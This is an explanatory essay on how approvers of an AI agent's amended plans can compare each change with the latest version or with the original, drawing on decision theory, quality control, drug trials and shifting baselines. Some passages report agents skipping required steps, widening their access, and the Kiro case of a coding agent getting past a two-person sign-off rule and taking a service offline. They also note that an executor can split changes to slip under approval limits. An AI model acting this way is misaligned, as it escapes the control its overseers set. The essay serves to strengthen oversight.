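# Judging Changes to an Approved Plan: Comparison with the Latest Version or with the Original

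## What are the two comparisons, and when does an approver have to choose between them?

An organisation that approves a plan usually has to approve changes to it as well. For example, a town council votes for a bridge, some months later the engineers report that the foundations must go deeper, and by the next spring the price of steel has risen. Each time, the council can compare the new plan with the version just before it or with the original. For the first change, the two comparisons are the same because there is only one earlier version. From the second change onwards, the council has to choose between them, though it may do so without noticing. After many changes, the two comparisons can give very different results.

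People who supervise AI agents face the same choice. An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that uses tools such as databases, e-mail or laboratory instruments to carry out a task over many steps. Its plan is likely to change along the way. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) survey methods for keeping agents within their permissions. They point out that the plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority, because an agent may discover a resource or pick a different tool only after seeing intermediate results.

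### How staged execution works

Staged execution means carrying out an approved plan in bounded steps, with checkpoints where someone can stop or amend it. In the simplest arrangement, one part of the system proposes a plan, an approver (the person, body or system whose consent the plan needs) accepts it, and an executor carries it out. When the executor meets something the plan does not cover, it pauses at a checkpoint and sends the approver an amendment, a proposed change that needs approval. If the approver accepts the amendment, work resumes under the amended plan. Otherwise, it resumes under the existing one.

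Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has argued for dividing the work of advanced AI in roughly this way. In his "open agency" model, some systems generate competing plans, others criticise them and help people choose one, and task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, under a schedule and a budget. Independent monitoring then guides revisions to the plan. These are roles, so a single capable model could fill several. Drexler does not specify which version of the plan the monitors should compare a revision with.

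The approver in such a system sees little of the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks five roles that a user can take as an agent's autonomy rises: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Only the observer is less involved than the approver. In this scheme the user may also be another AI system, so the approver need not be human.

Most of an agent's decisions never reach a checkpoint. Zhou and Zhang separate choices within a grant (the authority a user has delegated, under stated conditions) from changes that expand it. If the grant allows an agent to send a report to the company's contact at a partner firm, and a trusted directory lists Alice as that contact, sending it to Alice is a permitted choice. If a document the agent has retrieved contains a request to copy in Bob, sending him the report would expand the grant, so someone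 with the authority to expand it has to agree. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform whose coding agents edit files inside the user's own workflow and data folders without asking. Before writing anywhere else in the home directory, or submitting a workflow, an agent presents the action and waits for a yes or a no.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller example from a chemistry laboratory, where an agent used a real instrument to run measurements on a plate of 28 small reaction wells. The agent first drafted the limits of the campaign, which covered its objective, the metric, the instrument method, the volume and number of injections, and the wells the agent could use. An expert approved these limits once and separately switched on execution. The agent could then choose and submit measurements without further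 sign-off. It submitted 13 wells during the longest stretch without a message from a researcher, which lasted nearly eight and a half hours.

The plan had changed well before then. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for a measurement of every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The software could not amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval workflow. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation of their design. The case shows how soon a plan can need amending, and how easily designers can build a careful process for the first approval without building one for later changes. It is not an example of an agent escaping its limits, because the change came from the researcher in charge.

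### The customer-records example

An invented company wants to move its customer records to a new database. The head of operations approves an AI agent's plan, which costs $10,000 and gives the agent write access to three systems, letting it change their data as well as read it. Over the following weeks, the agent sends her ten amendments for ordinary reasons, such as duplicate entries that need cleaning or a billing system that turns out to hold addresses found nowhere else, and she approves them all. Each amendment raises the cost by 8% over the previous version, and six of them, including the tenth, each add one system.

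The plan now costs about $21,600, 116% more than the original, because each 8% increase applies to a cost that earlier amendments have already raised. It gives the agent write access to 9 systems. No single amendment raised the cost by more than 8% or added more than one system.

### The definitions

The *original baseline* is the plan as first approved, with its stated goal, limits, cost and permissions. It stays the same however many amendments follow. In the example, the original plan costs $10,000 and covers 3 systems. The *current state* is the plan as last amended, before the change now proposed. When the tenth amendment is proposed, the current plan costs about $19,990 and covers 8 systems.

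An approver can judge an amendment by how far the resulting plan departs from the plan as last amended (a *current-state comparison*) or from the plan first approved (an *original-baseline comparison*). If P₀ is the original plan, Pₙ is the plan after n amendments, and d measures the distance between two plans, then an approver judging the tenth amendment looks at d(P₁₀, P₉) in the first case and d(P₁₀, P₀) in the second. The measure can have several parts, and an approver can use one comparison for cost, say, and the other for permissions.

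In the *whole-plan test*, the approver asks whether she would accept the amended plan if it were submitted today as a new plan. She does not measure how far it differs from any earlier version.

| Method applied to the tenth amendment | Point of comparison | Cost | Write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-state comparison | $19,990 and 8 systems | up 8% | 1 more system |
| Original-baseline comparison | $10,000 and 3 systems | up 116% | 6 more systems |
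| Whole-plan test | none | is $21,600 acceptable today? | are 9 systems acceptable today? |

The whole-plan test can give a different answer from either comparison. If the company has bought a rival since the first approval and now has twice as many customers, $21,600 may be a fair price even though it is more than double the original. If a vendor has begun to offer the same service for $5,000, the head of operations should turn down even the unamended plan, which is identical to the original baseline.

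*Re-baselining* means formally replacing the original baseline with a later version and measuring change from that version instead. If the head of operations had re-baselined after the fifth amendment, when the plan stood at about $14,700, the final plan would be 47% over its baseline instead of 116%, though the company would pay the same amount.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents a protocol that makes something very like re-baselining a deliberate act. The person the agent works for approves a "root task contract", which fixes the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden outcomes and the resource limits. The agent can split its goals, replace them or delegate them, but a separate checker admits a change only if what the agent could do afterwards stays within both the goal it is revising and the root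 contract. Replacing the root contract requires that person's authorisation and begins a new "epoch", with a new execution. By contrast, an approver who relies on current-state comparison alone in effect re-baselines with every approval, without deciding to, because each approval moves the point from which she measures the next change.

### The plan as amended and the work as done

The current state is a version of the plan, and it can differ from what the executor has done. In the chemistry laboratory, the amended plan allowed 30 injections, and the campaign used 20. The instrument made 32 in all, because another 12 took place outside the campaign, most of them before its approval, and did not count towards the limit. All three totals are correct, but someone asking how far the campaign had exceeded its original limit of 20 could get a different answer depending on which one they used.

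An executor can also depart from a plan that nobody has amended. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that fix software faults under a prescribed sequence of phases, such as finding the fault, patching it and validating the patch. Agents sometimes skip a phase, for instance by submitting a patch they have not validated. Neither comparison would show a change, because the written plan is still the same. The researchers' monitor finds such departures by examining the record of the agent's steps.

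Even the record does not always settle the matter. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent whose purchase request times out. The order may or may not have gone through, and withdrawing the agent's permission will stop a second attempt without revealing whether the first succeeded. Records can also be incomplete. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), which proposes an architecture for systems of agents, notes that audit logs may show an agent's calls without recording which authority permitted them. An approver with such a log can see what the agent did but may be unable to match it to a version of the plan.

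Work already done also complicates the whole-plan test. By the tenth amendment, the agent may have spent $18,000 and moved most of the records. The head of operations can still ask whether she would approve a $21,600 plan from scratch, but in practice she is choosing between spending another $3,600 and stopping with the records split across two databases. An approver should know which question she is answering.

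### Why an amendment request contains only the latest difference

Designers of approval systems have good reasons to keep requests short. In the agent framework described in *SemaClaw* (2026), the software pauses when an agent tries to use a tool that needs consent. It sends the user the tool's name, the proposed arguments and a rationale, and the user can approve, deny or modify the request. The user needs this information to decide on the one action, and it doesn't have to mention the original plan. The decision also affects only the latest change, since the approver has already dealt with the earlier ones. Reviewing them all again at every checkpoint would take time and discourage close reading.

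Sensible advice can also lead an approver to compare a request with the latest version. Zhou and Zhang recommend that approval interfaces explain what additional access a request would permit and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. Additional access means access beyond the current grant, so a tenth request that followed this advice would list one more system. The head of operations would have to look elsewhere to learn that she began with 3 and will end with 9.

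Automatic checks have the same limitation if they cover only the next action. Zhu and Wang point out that a permission check on the next tool call establishes whether that call is allowed on its own, but not whether the growing set of goals still amounts to the task the person authorised. In their example, an agent recovers from an error with a tool it is allowed to use, and in doing so widens its reach from one account to every account.

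### Why neither comparison is obviously right

The case for current-state comparison is that plans must be able to change. A plan's authors have the least information when they write the first version. If the billing system does hold addresses that exist nowhere else, an agent that stays out of it will do the job badly, and an approver who treats departure from the original as a fault will push the agent to stay out. The original figure may also have been a poor estimate. On this view, the head of operations made ten informed decisions, each with a reason attached, and she consented to the plan with $21,600 and 9 systems by approving it one amendment at a time.

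But she consented to something in particular. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a proposal for agents that act under changing user instructions, treats a confirmation as covering one execution of one unchanged action. If the action or its consequences change, the proposal requires a new disclosure and a new approval. Permissions that outlast their purpose do cause harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 publicly reported failures involving AI agents and found 44 in which permissions or decisions delegated for one purpose had extended into broader activities. In one of them, Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, got past a rule that two people must sign off changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. These counts include only publicly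 reported failures, so they cannot show how common the problem is. Kiro's case also involved a grant of access that nobody reconsidered when the task changed, rather than a series of small amendments.

The strict view of consent does not settle the choice either, because all ten amendments satisfy it. The head of operations received a new request for every change and approved each one. Whether approving each change amounts to approving the combined change is still in dispute, and depends a good deal on what she was shown. She might have approved the tenth amendment if it was described as "8% more than last time" but refused it if it was described as "116% more than you first agreed", though both descriptions are accurate.

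## Why can every step be acceptable when the total is not?

An approver can accept each of ten small changes without being committed to accepting their sum, because "not noticeably worse than" is not a transitive relation. Even if the first amended plan is not noticeably worse than the original, and the second is not noticeably worse than the first, the second may be noticeably worse than the original. A transitive relation carries over along a chain. For example, if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cal, then Ann is taller than Cal. "Lives next door to" is not transitive, and the people at either end of a long enough row of neighbours can live on opposite sides of a city.

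### Differences too small to notice

The oldest form of the problem is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain surely cannot turn a heap into something else. So 9,999 grains make a heap, and so do 9,998. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* follows this reasoning to the absurd conclusion that a single grain makes a heap.

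The premise that one grain never matters is an example of a tolerance principle. According to Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, philosophers widely agree that such principles are compelling but false, and disagree about why nobody can point to the grain that matters. On the epistemic view, the word "heap" has an exact boundary that we don't know. Indeterminists hold that our use of the word never fixed one. Rory Collins objects that the epistemic view commits us to boundaries we cannot defend, and that supervaluationism, a leading indeterminist theory, cannot handle the blurred edges of the borderline cases themselves. He prefers fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. "An acceptable cost" is vague in the same way as "a heap", so an approver may be sure that $10,000 is acceptable and $100,000 is not, but unable to name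 a dollar at which the cost stops being acceptable.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce put the problem into mathematical form in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). Economists had generally assumed that indifference is transitive, and Luce worked out what preferences look like without that assumption. Luce's example, which Suzuki (2010) reproduces in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, involves someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. He is offered 401 cups, the first with one cube and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. He is indifferent between any cup and its neighbour, but he still prefers the first to the last.

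Luce called a preference of this kind a semiorder. When the number of options is finite, a person with such preferences prefers x to y exactly when

u(x) > u(y) + δ

where u measures how good each option is for that person and δ is a threshold that a difference must exceed before it counts. Suppose the drinker can notice only differences greater than a twentieth of a cube. Neighbouring cups differ by a fifth of that amount, so he could work through all 401, comparing each with the one before, and never object. If he kept the first cup on the table and compared every other cup with it, he would object at the sixth cup after it, with 394 still to come. His preferences are the same in both cases and follow one consistent scale.

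### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, turned the same structure into a problem about rational choice. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. The blog post *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) describes the device as having settings numbered from 0 to 1,000, where neighbouring settings feel the same to him but distant ones do not. Each week he may turn the dial up by one, for $10,000 in Elson's version, but he can never turn it down. At every setting he seems to have the same good reason to go on. At the top he has $10 million and is in agony, and would gladly give back all the money to be free of it.

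Quinn answers that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. But if he planned to stop at setting 10, he will still prefer to advance when he gets there, because setting 11 brings another $10,000 for a difference he cannot feel. Anyone who recommends sticking to the plan has to explain why an old decision should outweigh a present preference. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that advancing always satisfies the man's preferences better than staying put, but argues that it sometimes fails a further condition on what he ought to do. A man who cares only about money and pain may ask why he should accept that condition.

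Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy deny that neighbouring settings are really alike. As Tenenbaum and Raffman explain in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Arntzenius and McCarthy propose that the man first try the settings in various orders and describe the pain each time. Because he can tell the lowest setting from the highest, some neighbouring settings must differ in how often he uses each description. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next 96%. This difference is evidence of extra pain, and at some point the extra pain will no longer be worth the money.

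Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the proposal fails when every step carries the same risk. They imagine a smoker for whom each cigarette has a small, independent chance of causing the mutation that leads to cancer. The next cigarette always offers the same pleasure for the same risk, so there is no point at which smoking one more stops being worth it, though the risk from a lifetime of smoking is very high. Any repeated risk accumulates in this way. If each step has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in n steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% after 100 steps.

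Their own solution begins from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book or living without serious pain, which no single moment completes or ruins. Having such a project permits the man to refuse a turn of the dial even if that turn is worth taking on its own. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that these goals are graded rather than vague. On this view, less pain is always better, and nobody aims for a vague level of "sufficiently little" pain.

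Elson thinks the puzzle is a sorites after all, and that the vague question is whether this much more pain is worth this much more money. In his illustrative model, each turn of the dial brings 5 units of value in money, while the total badness of the pain is roughly 1.333 raised to the power of the setting. The tenth turn adds about 4.4 units of pain and is worth taking, but the eleventh adds about 5.9 and is not, and by setting 16 the man is worse off than when he started. So the claim that he always has reason to continue is false. However, a real person has no such formula and can't work out where to stop from Elson's answer. Elson also has to count a difference in pain as bad even though the person may be unable to feel it.

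The remaining option is to accept circular preferences. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality does not always require transitive preferences. The usual objection is that other people can exploit someone whose preferences are intransitive. Tenenbaum and Raffman's self-torturer, once at the highest setting, would pay extra to get back to zero. If someone sold him that return and then let him start again, he would lose money every time around.

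Whichever solution is right, the man will find each of the thousand steps acceptable if he compares each setting only with the one before. If he compares each setting with setting 0 instead, he will at some point find that he is worse off, because he would rather have no money and no pain than be at the highest settings. He can't find the best place to stop this way, but he can learn that he has gone too far.

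### How small steps add up

If an approver accepts any amendment that changes the plan by no more than t, n amendments can move the plan by as much as n × t. If t is a percentage of the latest version, the increases compound, and the plan can grow to (1 + t)ⁿ times its original size. Twenty increases of 5% add 165%, compared with 100% if they did not compound. The customer-records plan ended 116% over its original cost for the same reason.

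Lowering the limit on each amendment only delays a large total change. At 1% per amendment, a plan can still double in 70 amendments, and at 0.1% in 694. An executor who controls the size of the amendments can also get a large change past a low limit by splitting it into smaller amendments.

Harm may grow faster than distance from the original plan. If that plan was close to the best one available, small departures do very little harm and large ones do a great deal. A common first approximation is that harm grows with the square of the departure. If a step of one unit does 1 unit of harm, ten such steps judged one at a time add up to 10 units of harm. But if they all point the same way, the plan ends up 10 units from the original, and the harm is 10², or 100.

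Expanding the square shows where the missing 90 comes from:

(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)² = (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) + 2 × (the sum of xᵢxⱼ over all pairs of steps)

Judging each step separately counts each step's square but omits the terms for pairs of steps. Ten steps form 45 pairs. If each step is one unit long, a pair adds 2 when its steps go in the same direction and subtracts 2 when they go in opposite directions.

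If each step is independent of the others and equally likely to go up or down, the pairs cancel on average. The expected harm of the whole is then 10, the same figure the approver gets by judging the steps one at a time and adding up their harms. (In about one run in 500, all ten steps still go the same way by chance.) If the steps are still independent but each has a 60% chance of going up, the expected harm is 13.6 after 10 steps and 496 after 100, although the harms of the 100 single steps add up to only 100. So, on average, judging steps singly understates the harm only when the steps tend to share a direction, and overstates it when they tend to reverse one another. An approver who finds that nearly all past amendments went the same way has good reason to look at the total.

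An approver using current-state comparison can avoid this mistake. The tenth step raises the harm from 81 to 100, so it adds 19. If she counted 19 for that step, and 1, 3, 5 and so on for the earlier ones, her total would be 100. But she can work out the 19 only if she knows that the plan is already nine units from the original.

The calculation also assumes that harm should still be measured from the original plan. If circumstances have changed and the best plan now lies ten units away, ten steps towards it reduce the harm from 100 to zero.

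### Net change and the total amount of changing

The direct distance between two places is never longer than a route that passes through a third. Mathematicians call this the triangle inequality, and for a series of plans it gives

d(P₀, Pₙ) ≤ d(P₀, P₁) + d(P₁, P₂) + … + d(Pₙ₋₁, Pₙ)

An approver who adds up the sizes of all the amendments never understates how far the plan has moved from the original, even if she never looks at the original again. If she instead tests each amendment against a limit without keeping a total, she understates the movement, because each test leaves out the earlier amendments.

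The guarantee that the total change is no larger than the sum of the steps holds only for true distances measured in a fixed unit. It fails if harm grows with the square of the distance, since ten one-unit steps, judged separately, add up to 10 units of harm, while the full ten-unit change does 100. It also fails for percentages of a changing base, because they compound. A running total in dollars would be exact.

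The running total can also overstate how far the plan has moved, because it measures all the changing and not only the net result.

| Sequence of changes | Largest step | Net change | Total amount of changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps of +1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Five steps of +1 and five of −1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| One step of +10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Net change is the better measure when only the final plan matters, such as when an approver wants to know what the company will pay. The total of all changes is more useful when each change does harm in itself. If an agent gains access to the payroll system, loses it and gains it again, it ends with access to only one more system, but the company has had to set up that access correctly twice. An approver who looks only at the size of the latest step learns neither the net change nor the total.

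### Comparing readings with the last one or with a target

Quality control has the same problem. A simple monitor compares each reading with the previous one and raises an alarm if the gap is too large. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, accumulates departures from a fixed target. To detect upward drift, the operator starts with S₀ = 0 and after each reading x calculates

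Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − target − k)

Here k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart signals when S exceeds a chosen limit, h. A second sum, built the same way, detects downward drift.

For example, a machine is meant to put 100 grams of rice in each bag. The simple monitor raises an alarm when a bag differs from the previous one by more than 3 grams. The CUSUM chart has an allowance of 1 gram and a limit of 5 grams. As the machine wears, each bag comes out 1 gram heavier than the one before.

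| Bag | Weight (grams) | Change from last bag | Departure from target | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 102 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 103 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 104 | 1 | 4 | 6 (alarm) |

The simple monitor would still not have signalled at 150 grams. A monitor that compared every bag with the 100-gram target, with the same 3-gram allowance, would have detected the drift at the fourth bag, as the CUSUM chart did. The CUSUM chart can also detect small, persistent errors that this fixed test misses. If the machine jumps to 102 grams and stays there, every bag passes the fixed test, but the CUSUM rises by 1 with each bag and signals at the sixth. If the weights alternate between 101 and 99 grams, the CUSUM stays at zero.

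The chart depends on having the right target. If the manufacturer decides that 102 grams is the right weight, the sum will keep rising until someone resets the target, which is a form of re-baselining.

### Biocreep

Drug regulators have long worried about this kind of drift. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. Doctors may accept a small loss of effect if the new treatment has some other advantage. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes the danger that a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials, and treatments get worse over time.

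*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, explains that regulators want researchers to set the margin at the narrower of two limits. The first typically aims to preserve at least half of the existing treatment's effect, and the second is the smallest difference that matters clinically. If only the first limit applied, and each new drug kept exactly half the effect of the one before, the third new drug would have an eighth of the original effect.

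Such a steep fall is unlikely when trials are well run. A drug exactly at the margin has a nominal 2.5% chance of passing, so three in a row would pass about once in 64,000 attempts. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* explains that if 10% of participants cross over to the other treatment, the two groups become more alike, and the chance of wrongly declaring the new drug non-inferior can rise to between 8% and 10%. With a 10% chance of passing, three such drugs in a row would pass once in 1,000 attempts. Drugs only slightly worse than their comparator pass far more easily, so a slow decline is more likely than a steep one.

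One remedy is to keep a fixed point of comparison. *A victim of its own progress*, a 2026 article on migraine drugs, recommends tying margins at least partly to the trials that first tested the comparator against a placebo. According to *Through the looking glass*, the European Medicines Agency has gone further and suggested that non-inferiority trials include a placebo group wherever possible. This would often be unethical, because some patients would go without a treatment known to prolong life.

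A simulation can change the comparator while holding everything else constant. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated automatic approval of updates to diagnostic software. They scored each version on sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update passed only if it was shown to be no more than 5 percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one. Some rules compared the update with the last approved version, and others with the first version or with every version approved so far.

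In one simulation, the researchers tried to produce biocreep. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the roles switching each time, so every pair of updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average specificity of the version in use at the end. The results for sensitivity were almost the same.

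| Point of comparison | Steady decline | Improvement, then alternating decline and improvement |
|---|---|---|
| First version kept, no updates | 0.787 | 0.697 |
| Last approved version | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| First version | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Every approved version | 0.781 | 0.799 |

Comparing each update with the last approved version allowed quality to decline steadily, even though every update had to be better in some respect. Comparing with the first version largely prevented this. In the second simulation, comparing with the last approved version worked better. The first version was poor, so an update could lose much of the later improvement and still pass. A fixed baseline therefore protects the original standard but not later gains.

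Comparing each proposal with every approved version did well in both simulations because it protected both the original standard and the later gains. It also used stricter statistical tests, which made it slower to accept good updates. When every proposal was 4 points better than the version in use, average specificity over the run was 0.753, against 0.770 when proposals were compared only with the last version.

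Even this rule failed when conditions kept changing and the better of two versions at one time became the worse at another. Specificity under the rule ended at 0.632, while keeping the first version would have given 0.772. Feng and colleagues also found that the rule could not limit bad approvals indefinitely without losing many good ones. They suggest that human experts could do a comprehensive review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

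## Do people lose sight of the starting point?

In Feng and colleagues' simulations, the approval rules could use every earlier version. People judging a change often have only their memory, what a predecessor told them and the document in front of them. If they no longer have the original in mind, they will compare the change with a more recent version, whether or not they mean to.

### Shifting-baseline syndrome

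In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly published a one-page essay, "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries". He argued that scientists tend to take the fish stocks and mix of species at the start of their careers as the baseline, and measure later losses against it. By the time the next generation starts work, stocks have fallen further, and the lower level becomes the new baseline. Each generation can be right about the changes in its own time while the profession as a whole loses track of most of the decline.

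People had observed this effect before it was called shifting baseline syndrome. Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, quote a 1903 report by H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official. Fishers had been asked whether the supply of Murray cod was the "same as before" or "falling off", and Dannevig noticed that their answers changed steadily with age. He took this as a sign of where the stock was heading.

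Researchers have since distinguished two forms of the syndrome. In generational amnesia, newcomers never knew the earlier state. In personal amnesia, people who knew the earlier state forget it and come to believe things were always much as they are now.

Papworth and colleagues proposed in 2009 that two conditions must hold before anyone diagnoses either form of amnesia. The environment must have changed, and the changes people report must be consistent with the biological records. If both conditions hold, a difference between younger and older people's reports suggests generational amnesia, while a belief that present conditions also held in the past suggests personal amnesia. The check against records matters because older people may remember their youth as better than it was. In one of the researchers' case studies, in a Yorkshire village, younger residents were less aware than older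 ones of how the numbers of common birds had changed over 20 years.

*Shifting baseline syndrome*, by Soga and Gaston, reviews similar findings from other places. In the upper Gulf of California, where fishery resources had declined by at least 60% in 50 years, younger fishers named about a quarter as many depleted species and fishing sites as older fishers did. In the Raja Ampat islands of Indonesia, younger fishers remembered less abundance in the past, so they perceived a smaller decline.

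Soga and Gaston identify three reasons people lose sight of the starting point: a lack of historical data, less contact with nature, and less knowledge of it. The data often begin too late. Most European biodiversity monitoring schemes started near the end of the twentieth century, when human impact was already more than half what it is now.

The first consequence they describe is that people tolerate further damage. The second is that people change their minds about what a healthy environment looks like. In north-central Arizona, where a century of preventing fires had made the pine forests much denser, rural residents were less willing than others to support thinning. The researchers who surveyed them inferred that they had grown used to dense forest, although people who live beside a forest may have other reasons to oppose felling and controlled burning. The third consequence is that officials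 set the wrong targets. People have fished the Dogger Bank in the North Sea since before the sixteenth century, but planners based its conservation targets only on present-day data. These consequences can also make their cause worse, because people who see little decline do little to stop it, and the next generation starts from an even lower level.

The concept of shifting baselines has critics. According to Alleway and colleagues, researchers have shown that people's baselines vary over time but have little evidence on why whole groups shift together without noticing. Some studies have found that shifting baselines have little or no effect on how people perceive environmental change. An old baseline can also mislead. People may imagine a pristine past that never existed, and colonisers used such ideas to justify taking land from the Indigenous communities that had looked after it. When a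 depleted species recovers, people who have grown used to its absence may see it as invasive. Soga and Gaston agree that no single baseline is correct. Similarly, the original version of a plan is not right just because the approver has forgotten it.

### The reviewer who joins midway

Staff turnover can produce generational amnesia within months. Suppose the head of operations in the customer-records example leaves after the fifth amendment, and her successor approves the other five. If he compares the plan only with the version he inherited, he sees a rise of 47% instead of 116%. The effect is the same as if the company had re-baselined at the handover, though nobody decided to.

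The successor never saw the original plan, so he can't have forgotten it, and a copy would correct his mistake. A head of operations who stayed for all ten amendments has already seen the original and may have it in a folder she never opens, so another copy is less likely to help her. Soga and Gaston make a similar point about the environment, where even very good records have not always convinced people that conditions have changed.

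### How a reference point moves

An approver who stays throughout may still stop judging from where she began. Her reference point is the level from which she perceives gains, losses or change, and it can move. The idea is central to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They proposed that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and not as total amounts of wealth. In a later version of the theory, the standard formula for the value of a gain or loss of size x is

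value of a gain = x^0.88

value of a loss = −2.25 × x^0.88

The factor of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. The exponent of 0.88 makes each further unit of gain or loss count for a little less than the one before. Kahneman and Tversky did not specify how the reference point changes over time.

*Reference Point Adaptation* (Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2006) estimated how far people's reference points move after a gain or a loss. It asked 138 finance students to imagine buying a share for $30, learning a month later that it had risen to $36, and then naming the price that would make them just as happy this month. The average answer was $40.24. If happiness depends on how far the price is above the reference point, the students needed another $6 gain, so their reference point must have risen by $4.24, from $30 to $34.24. Another 141 students imagined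 that the share had fallen to $24 and named the price that would make them just as sad again. Their average answer was $21.49, which implies that their reference point had fallen by only $2.51.

The researchers suggest that people adapt more slowly to losses because adapting slowly is less painful. A second loss hurts less when people add it to the first than when they treat it as a new loss. The economist Richard Thaler gives the example of two $50 parking tickets, which may feel worse than one for $100.

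Arkes and colleagues also ran an experiment with money at stake. A hundred students held shares that had cost $20 and had since moved to $26 or $14. The students stated the lowest price at which they would sell before a coin toss moved the price again. The researchers estimated from these answers that the reference point had moved by $5.75 after the $6 gain and $5.13 after the $6 loss. People again adapted more to gains, but this time they seemed to adapt almost fully to losses as well. The estimates depend on the assumed value function, and the researchers used an exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.88 because 0.88 left some answers with no solution. The direction of the difference between gains and losses is therefore better established than its size.

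In another version, the students sold the share at its new price and later bought it back at the same price. This left their wealth unchanged, but their reference points moved by $5.83 on average instead of $5.44. The researchers think that a sale closes one mental account and the repurchase opens another. An approver who signs an amendment may similarly close the account on the old figure and open one at the new, though this is only an analogy. The extra movement did not appear in one of the team's questionnaires, where students watched a coin flip decide the price.

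A person's reference point can change over time and still depend on the starting point. In *Reference Point Formation Over Time*, Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007) showed students a series of share prices and asked at what selling price they would feel neither happy nor unhappy. The purchase price and the current price influenced the answers most. The average of the prices in between had some influence, the highest price had a little, and the lowest had almost none.

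The published version, *Reference-Point Formation and Updating*, concludes that reference prices are "not recursive". A recursive reference point moves part of the way towards the latest price at each update. If it moves halfway each time, the first price keeps half its weight after one update and about a thousandth after ten. The students did not discount the first price this way. On this evidence, an approver who was there at the start may still give the original cost some weight, however many amendments follow. But the students had just seen the first price, whereas an approver may have to remember the original cost for months.

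### Why a moving reference point is not enough

Prospect theory predicts that a loss feels worse when it is split into small steps and people get used to each one before the next. A single loss of 10 has a weight of 2.25 × 10^0.88, or about 17.1. Ten losses of 1 have a weight of 2.25 each, or 22.5 in total, if the reference point adjusts fully after each loss. This contradicts the explanation many people would give for why approvers accept small steps, which is that they get used to each one and judge the next from there.

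The difference grows with each step. If the approver still measures from the original, the tenth loss adds only about 1.5 to what she already feels. If her reference point has moved, the tenth loss weighs 2.25, the same as the first. She should therefore be more reluctant to approve the tenth amendment if she has adapted to the first nine than if she has not.

The explanation still fails when amendments bring benefits, as they usually do. Suppose a change is split into ten parts, each with a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the cost, and the approver judges each part against the latest version of the plan. Splitting raises the total weight she gives to the benefits and to the costs by the same factor, about 1.32, so if she would refuse the whole change, she would also refuse every part.

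Something else must make the small steps acceptable, and the obvious possibility is that she does not notice them. She may not be paying attention, or the steps may fall below a threshold like the one in Luce's model of the coffee drinker. The last row of the table adds a threshold of 1.5, below which a loss has no weight.

| How the loss of 10 arrives | Total weight |
|---|---|
| All at once | 17.1 |
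| Ten losses of 1, measured from the original | 17.1 |
| Ten losses of 1, each from an updated reference point | 22.5 |
| Ten losses of 1, each from an updated reference point, with losses under 1.5 unnoticed | 0 |

As with the coffee drinker, the threshold hides the whole series only if her point of comparison moves. If she measured from the original, she would notice at the second loss, when the total reached 2.

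Whether the approver notices the losses then depends on how far her reference point moves after each one. In the paid experiment by Arkes and colleagues, the reference point moved about 86% of the way to the new level after a loss. If hers did the same after every loss of 1, she would never be more than 1.2 below it, and with a threshold of 1.5 she would notice none of the losses. In the questionnaire, the reference point moved only 42% of the way. At that rate, the second loss would leave her 1.58 below her reference point, and she would notice.

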